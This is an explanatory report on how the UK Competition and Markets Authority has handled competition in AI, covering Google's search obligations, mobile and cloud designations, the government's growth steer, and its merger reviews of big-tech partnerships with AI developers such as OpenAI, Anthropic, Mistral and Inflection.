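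It is hard to know how much Google would have done without the rule. In March 2026, Google said it was developing a way for publishers to opt out of AI features in search, and the CMA took this as a sign that compliance would not be very burdensome. But the announcement came about two months after the CMA's proposal. PPC Land's *UK regulator forces Google to give publishers AI opt-out rights today* reports that Google needed nine months to introduce controls for individual pages. Publishers may therefore have to wait until about March 2027, more than two years after the investigation began. That is slow for a regime the CMA had said would let it respond quickly.

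The CMA has also decided to impose a ranking requirement in its *Fair ranking CR final decision*. Under the January proposal, Google would have to show the CMA that it ranked results fairly, including in AI features. This is a binding form of the fair dealing principle, because it would make it harder for Google to favour its own services.

Consumer advocates and researchers wanted the CMA to do more for rival search engines. Which? (2026), a consumer organisation, supported the proposals as "important first steps" but asked for further measures to open the market. KGI (2026), a technology policy institute at Georgetown University, argued that the proposals would do little to open distribution channels or give competitors the data they needed. This criticism is serious because a new search company still lacks Google's data and its place on people's phones, even though publishers can now withhold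 articles from Google's AI.

### Phones, office software and the cloud

In April 2024, the CMA named search, mobile platforms and productivity software as possible targets for its new powers because they are important ways for AI services to reach users. It has since pursued all three.

The CMA designated Apple and Google in mobile platforms on 22 October 2025. Almost all UK phones run on their operating systems, so the two companies can decide how easily someone else's AI assistant works with the phone's other functions. Kennedys reports that the CMA turned to commitments from both companies. Commitments can be quicker to agree than formal rules, but they give the companies more influence over the terms.

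The October 2026 proposal to designate Microsoft in business software could eventually let the CMA write rules about how Microsoft links Copilot to its other office products, but the proposal itself gave Microsoft no new duties.

The CMA had also named compute as a possible target. Its market investigation into cloud computing ended on 31 July 2025 after nearly two years, when an independent panel found that competition was not working well. Amazon and Microsoft each had 30–40% of UK customer spending on cloud infrastructure. The panel objected to technical barriers and fees that made switching harder, and to Microsoft's terms for customers running its software on competitors' clouds. It ordered no remedies but recommended that the CMA consider strategic market status for both companies, which would require another investigation. The CMA still had no binding rule applying the access principle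 to AI chips.

### The government's growth steer

As the CMA began to use its new powers, the government pressed it to do more for economic growth. In January 2025, ministers replaced the CMA's chair, Marcus Bokkerink, with an interim chair, Doug Gurr, a former head of Amazon's UK business. In May, they issued a strategic steer, a statement of the government's priorities, asking the CMA to support growth and investment, to use its digital markets powers flexibly and proportionately, and to avoid duplicating work by regulators abroad. The steer does not bind the CMA, which makes its own decisions on cases.

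Supporters argued that slow or unpredictable regulation discouraged investment in Britain. Critics feared that the government was weakening the CMA just as it gained powers over the largest technology firms. Gurr's appointment especially troubled them because the CMA was investigating the cloud market, where Amazon was one of the two leading suppliers.

The CMA's record since then does not fully support either the hopes or the fears. After receiving the steer, it designated Google and Apple, imposed the publisher requirement on Google, and proposed to designate Microsoft. But it has relied on commitments for mobile platforms, and the cloud panel left any action against Amazon and Microsoft to a later investigation. These gentler choices are consistent with the steer, but the steer may not have caused them, since the Act itself requires conduct rules to be proportionate.

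## Why did the CMA warn of an "interconnected web" of partnerships, and what did its merger reviews find?

The CMA feared that the largest technology firms could use partnerships to gain power over AI developers without buying them. It examined five deals under merger law and announced its decisions between May 2024 and March 2025. It decided that it had no power to review four of them, so it did not rule on whether they harmed competition. The fifth, in which Microsoft hired most of the staff of the start-up Inflection AI, did qualify for a merger investigation, and the CMA cleared it after assessing its effect on competition.

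### Three linked risks

In its update paper, the CMA described three risks. A firm that controls an input such as compute, data or expertise could restrict access to it. A firm that controls a route to customers, such as a phone or an office suite, could steer them towards its own AI services. Partnerships could also strengthen or extend the power large firms already had. One deal can involve all three risks. A cloud provider might supply a developer with scarce chips, receive its best model on exclusive terms, and build that model into office software that competitors cannot match.

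The CMA thought the largest firms might have both the ability and the incentive to shape these markets in their own interests. Their ability came from controlling inputs and routes to customers, directly or through partners. Their incentive was partly defensive, because AI might disrupt markets in which they were already strong. A search company, for example, might give up some income from renting out chips to weaken a chatbot that could replace its search engine. The CMA did not say that any firm had done this.

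A developer that needs chips and customers has little bargaining power against a firm that can supply both. The CMA was concerned that large firms might use deals to "quash competitive threats", even before it was clear whether a developer would become a serious competitor. It also suspected that companies had structured some deals to avoid merger rules.

But the CMA conceded that partnerships may be "an essential ingredient for the success of independent developers". With chips in short supply, a start-up without a cloud partner might be unable to train a competitive model. If the CMA discouraged every such deal, the large firms could face fewer competitors.

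### What the CMA counted

The CMA said it had found an "interconnected web" of over 90 partnerships involving Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, Apple and Nvidia, which it called the GAMMAN firms. According to its technical report, the CMA searched public sources for deals made since 2019. It included cash investments and any relationship that either company publicly described as a partnership or collaboration.

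These deals varied widely. Microsoft supplied OpenAI with compute, Reddit gave Google access to its data, and Amazon offered Cohere's models to its cloud customers. Meta ran a start-up programme with the open-model host Hugging Face and the cloud company Scaleway. Some deals were exclusive or gave one partner priority. Most did not appear to involve a stake of 50% or more. GAMMAN firms often backed the same start-up, as Google and Nvidia did with the video company Runway.

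The diagram in the update paper showed only a selection of the deals between GAMMAN firms and model developers. A second diagram, in the technical report, covered companies that supplied data or tools, or that built models into products. The CMA left out Apple's AI investments because it could not confirm that they involved foundation models.

The count is good evidence that the same few firms had ties across much of the industry, but it does not measure their influence. A listing in Amazon's model catalogue counts the same as Microsoft's multibillion-dollar investment in OpenAI. Public sources also omit some of the most important terms. According to the CMA's *Alphabet Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024), a side letter let Google consult with and advise Anthropic's management on significant business issues. The two companies signed the first version in October 2022. The CMA learned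 of these rights on 18 April 2024, two days after it published the technical report.

### Four warning signs in Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI

The CMA listed four features that would make a partnership more worrying: power over an important input, highly capable models, power in markets where companies could use those models, and influence over the other partner's decisions. The evidence in the CMA's *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025) suggests that the partnership had all four.

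Microsoft was one of three cloud companies with strong positions in the supply of AI compute, and until January 2025 it was OpenAI's exclusive supplier. Business customers surveyed by the CMA considered OpenAI's models the best available. Microsoft also had strong positions in office software and desktop operating systems, and it had quickly added Copilot to both. The CMA was mainly concerned that Microsoft could hurt competing cloud providers and software companies by restricting their access to OpenAI's models.

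Microsoft had invested over $13 billion in OpenAI, more than anyone else, and held an exclusive licence to most of its intellectual property, although OpenAI kept the same rights for itself. The two companies shared revenue, and their senior managers were in regular contact. These ties gave Microsoft influence beyond its formal powers, which did not include the right to appoint a director.

An episode from early 2023 shows why this could matter to competitors. OpenAI approached Microsoft about a proposed collaboration with a company whose software competed with a Microsoft product. The collaboration did not go ahead, and the other company apparently built its product using ordinary paid access to OpenAI's models. The CMA removed many details from the published decision at the companies' request, so outsiders cannot tell how much Microsoft contributed to this outcome.

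### What counts as a merger

A deal can have all four warning signs and still fall outside merger law. To create a *relevant merger situation*, which is what gives the CMA power to review a deal, it had to meet three conditions at the time of the first four decisions:

1. Two businesses come under common ownership or control.
2. The target has UK turnover above £70 million, or the two businesses together supply at least 25% of some product or service in the UK and the deal increases their share.
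3. The CMA acts within four months of the deal's completion or of learning the important facts, whichever is later.

Only when a deal meets these conditions does the CMA go on to ask whether it would substantially lessen competition.

Control has three levels. The lowest is *material influence*, the ability to influence a company's commercial policy, perhaps through votes, a board seat or a supply contract. Above it is *de facto control*, the ability to determine that policy without a controlling shareholding. The highest is legal control through a controlling interest. As the law firm Macfarlanes explains, moving up a level can count as a new merger. But an investor can gain much more material influence without reaching the next level.

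### The five decisions

| Deal | Decision | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and Mistral AI | 17 May 2024 | No jurisdiction: no material influence |
| Microsoft and Inflection AI | 4 September 2024 | Qualified as a merger; cleared |
| Amazon and Anthropic | 27 September 2024 | No jurisdiction: below the size thresholds |
| Alphabet and Anthropic | 19 November 2024 | No jurisdiction: no material influence |
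| Microsoft and OpenAI | 5 March 2025 | No jurisdiction: no new level of control |

Mistral was the easiest case. *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with Mistral AI* (2024) found that Microsoft had invested €15 million in bonds that could convert into less than 1% of Mistral. Microsoft had no board seat or special veto. The CMA also considered whether Mistral depended on Microsoft for compute or customers. It said such dependence could create material influence, especially if a contract was exclusive or restricted how the developer sold its models. But Microsoft supplied only a modest share of Mistral's compute, and Mistral also offered its models through Amazon and others.

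The Inflection case tested whether a company could avoid merger law by hiring a start-up's staff instead of buying its shares. In March 2024, Microsoft hired almost all of Inflection's team, including co-founders Mustafa Suleyman and Karén Simonyan. It also paid for a non-exclusive licence to Inflection's intellectual property and for a promise from Inflection and its shareholders not to sue over the hiring. Microsoft argued that the employees had each chosen to change jobs, and that Inflection still owned its chatbot, Pi.

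In *Microsoft Corporation's hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024), the CMA rejected this argument and treated the hiring and licence together as the acquisition of part of a business. It reasoned that AI products quickly become obsolete without the people who develop them, so the team and its know-how were the core of Inflection's business. Microsoft could use that team and know-how to continue Inflection's work on consumer AI. This precedent makes it harder for a company to avoid merger review by hiring a start-up's staff without buying the start-up itself.

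Once it had jurisdiction, the CMA found little harm to competition. Pi had a very small share of visits to chatbot websites in the UK and had struggled to keep or add users. Its selling point was emotional intelligence, but competitors did not see this as a serious threat and could copy its features if customers valued them. Inflection's business service was still at an early stage, and no potential customer who had engaged with it identified anything that made it more attractive than established competitors.

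Amazon's investment in Anthropic was much larger, at $4 billion, and Amazon became Anthropic's primary cloud provider. But according to the CMA's *Amazon.com Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024), Anthropic's UK turnover was not above £70 million. The CMA also found no product or service for which the two companies met the 25% test, so it did not decide whether Amazon had material influence. Of the five decisions, this one is the least informative about the CMA's original warning.

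The Alphabet decision is more detailed because the CMA examined Google's influence over Anthropic and reviewed a large volume of internal documents. Google's shares carried no votes, it had no board seat, and its compute and distribution deals were not exclusive. Other investors had the same or similar consultation rights. The CMA found no evidence that Google could materially influence Anthropic, and Anthropic's UK turnover was also too low to meet the turnover test for a merger review.

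### Why the CMA could not review Microsoft and OpenAI

After a leadership crisis at OpenAI in November 2023, the CMA began looking into whether Microsoft had moved from influencing the company to controlling it. OpenAI's board had dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and Microsoft had offered jobs to him and any staff who wanted to follow. Most of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave, and the company reinstated Altman within days.

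The CMA found that Microsoft had less than an hour's notice before OpenAI publicly announced Altman's dismissal. Altman might not have returned without Microsoft's support, but that support was not decisive, because OpenAI's executives and staff had also put pressure on the board.

OpenAI could also act against Microsoft's interests. It launched a version of ChatGPT aimed at Microsoft's business customers, and in October 2024 it raised $6.6 billion from investors that included Nvidia and SoftBank. In January 2025, Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to supply new computing capacity in return for a right of first refusal, though it kept exclusivity over the compute for the paid access OpenAI offers other businesses. The CMA gave this change particular weight when it concluded that Microsoft had a high degree of material influence but not control.

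Microsoft had held material influence over OpenAI since its first investment in 2019, but the CMA had not investigated then because the industry was young and OpenAI was not selling anything in the UK. The CMA looked at the partnership again in February 2023, after Microsoft had agreed to invest another $10 billion, and decided that the level of control had not changed. By the time OpenAI had become one of the world's leading developers, the CMA was too late to review the original influence, and nothing since had amounted to a new merger.

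In the Inflection case, the CMA counted ChatGPT among Microsoft's products when it calculated Microsoft's share of the chatbot market, because of Microsoft's influence over OpenAI. Oddly, the CMA could use that influence to help establish jurisdiction over a small competitor, but could not review the partnership that created it.

The process was also slow. According to its *Microsoft / OpenAI partnership merger inquiry* (2023), the CMA invited comments on 8 December 2023 but did not formally launch its merger inquiry until 4 March 2025. It announced its decision the next day. Bloomberg Law's headline, *Microsoft’s $13 Billion OpenAI Tie-Up Cleared by UK Watchdog* (2025), is misleading, because the CMA did not clear the partnership and said in its decision that it had not ruled out competition concerns. Joel Bamford, the CMA's head of mergers, made the same point publicly, according to ITPro's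 *The CMA just dropped its probe into the Microsoft–OpenAI deal*.

### Was the warning overdrawn, or was the law too narrow?

People who think the CMA exaggerated can point to how loose some of the deals were. CCIA (2024), an industry association whose members include Amazon, argued that Amazon's minority stake and non-exclusive contracts would not let it influence Anthropic's strategy. Hirst (2024), in *UK decision not to probe Microsoft-Mistral leaves more questions than answers*, called the grounds for suspecting Microsoft "threadbare" and the CMA's dependency test vague. Start-ups may find it harder to raise money if a vague test leaves investors unable to predict which deals will be investigated. Fortune (2024) reported that EU regulators did not open a formal merger investigation into Microsoft and OpenAI either, because they thought the partnership fell short of a takeover.

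However, if merger law applies only to deals that resemble takeovers, it can miss influence that comes from compute contracts and licences. The CMA had said in its update paper that some harmful arrangements might fall outside the rules. The Law Society of Ireland reported a claim that the CMA was "defanged" (*Britain ends probe into Microsoft's AI deal*, 2025). The OpenAI decision came soon after ministers replaced the CMA's chair, but the time limit and the level of control explain the result without political pressure.

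The criticism that the CMA exaggerated is persuasive for Mistral and for Google's stake in Anthropic, where the CMA looked for influence and found none. It is much weaker for OpenAI, where the CMA found strong influence but could not assess the effect on competition. Amazon's deal is not evidence for either side, because the CMA found that it fell below the size thresholds and went no further.

The turnover threshold also suits AI start-ups poorly because it uses sales in the previous financial year. A developer can be technically important and growing quickly but still fall below it when a large firm invests. Anthropic was below the threshold in 2024, but its revenue has since grown a great deal.

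Parliament has since fixed part of this problem. Under the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, the CMA can now review a deal if one company has at least 33% of the UK supply of a good or service and UK turnover above £350 million, and the other has a sufficient connection to the UK, even if its UK sales are very low. Amazon might meet this test through its share of UK cloud spending. The CMA would still have to show that Amazon had gained at least material influence, and the new test would not have solved the timing problem with OpenAI.

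### What other authorities said

In July 2024, the CMA issued a joint statement on AI competition with the European Commission, the US Department of Justice and the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC). They described much the same three risks as the CMA had, including the use of partnerships to steer markets in favour of large firms. The statement gave them no new powers, and each continued to apply its own law.

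In January 2025, FTC staff published a report on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and on Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. The FTC had used its power to demand information from companies, which did not require it to show first that the deals were mergers. Staff found that the cloud companies had gained rights to revenue and consultation, and that the developers had to spend much of the money they received on their investors' cloud services. Staff warned that such terms could make it harder for developers to switch cloud providers and could give cloud companies access to sensitive information about a competitor.

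The FTC report did not find that the partnerships were illegal, but it examined the deals' effects more directly than four of the CMA's five decisions, which could not go beyond the question of jurisdiction. Such a study is useful when a regulator suspects that contracts matter more than shareholdings, although the regulator still needs a legal basis to change those contracts.

### More partners, but many of the same firms

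OpenAI became less dependent on Microsoft after the CMA's decision. In October 2025, the two companies announced that Microsoft would hold about 27% of a restructured OpenAI and give up its right of first refusal over new compute. OpenAI also agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. The following month, it signed a $38 billion cloud contract with Amazon. These deals weaken the argument that Microsoft could keep OpenAI tied to a single supplier.

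They also connected the large firms more closely to both leading developers. In November 2025, Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic and Nvidia up to $10 billion, while Anthropic committed to buying $30 billion of compute from Microsoft. Amazon and Google were already investors in Anthropic and suppliers to it. Microsoft and Nvidia therefore had financial ties to both OpenAI and Anthropic, and Amazon supplied compute to both.

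It is harder for a supplier to control a developer that has other suppliers. But the CMA reviews mergers one deal at a time, so it may find no material influence in any of them even if a few firms together supply most of the industry's money and compute. Its merger tests can therefore miss the kind of concentration it described as an "interconnected web".

Anthropic's flotation in November 2026 let it raise money from public investors as well as technology firms, so a cloud company is less likely to be able to control it by threatening to withhold investment. The flotation does less to reduce Anthropic's dependence on cloud companies' data centres, because Anthropic had already committed to buying enormous amounts of compute.
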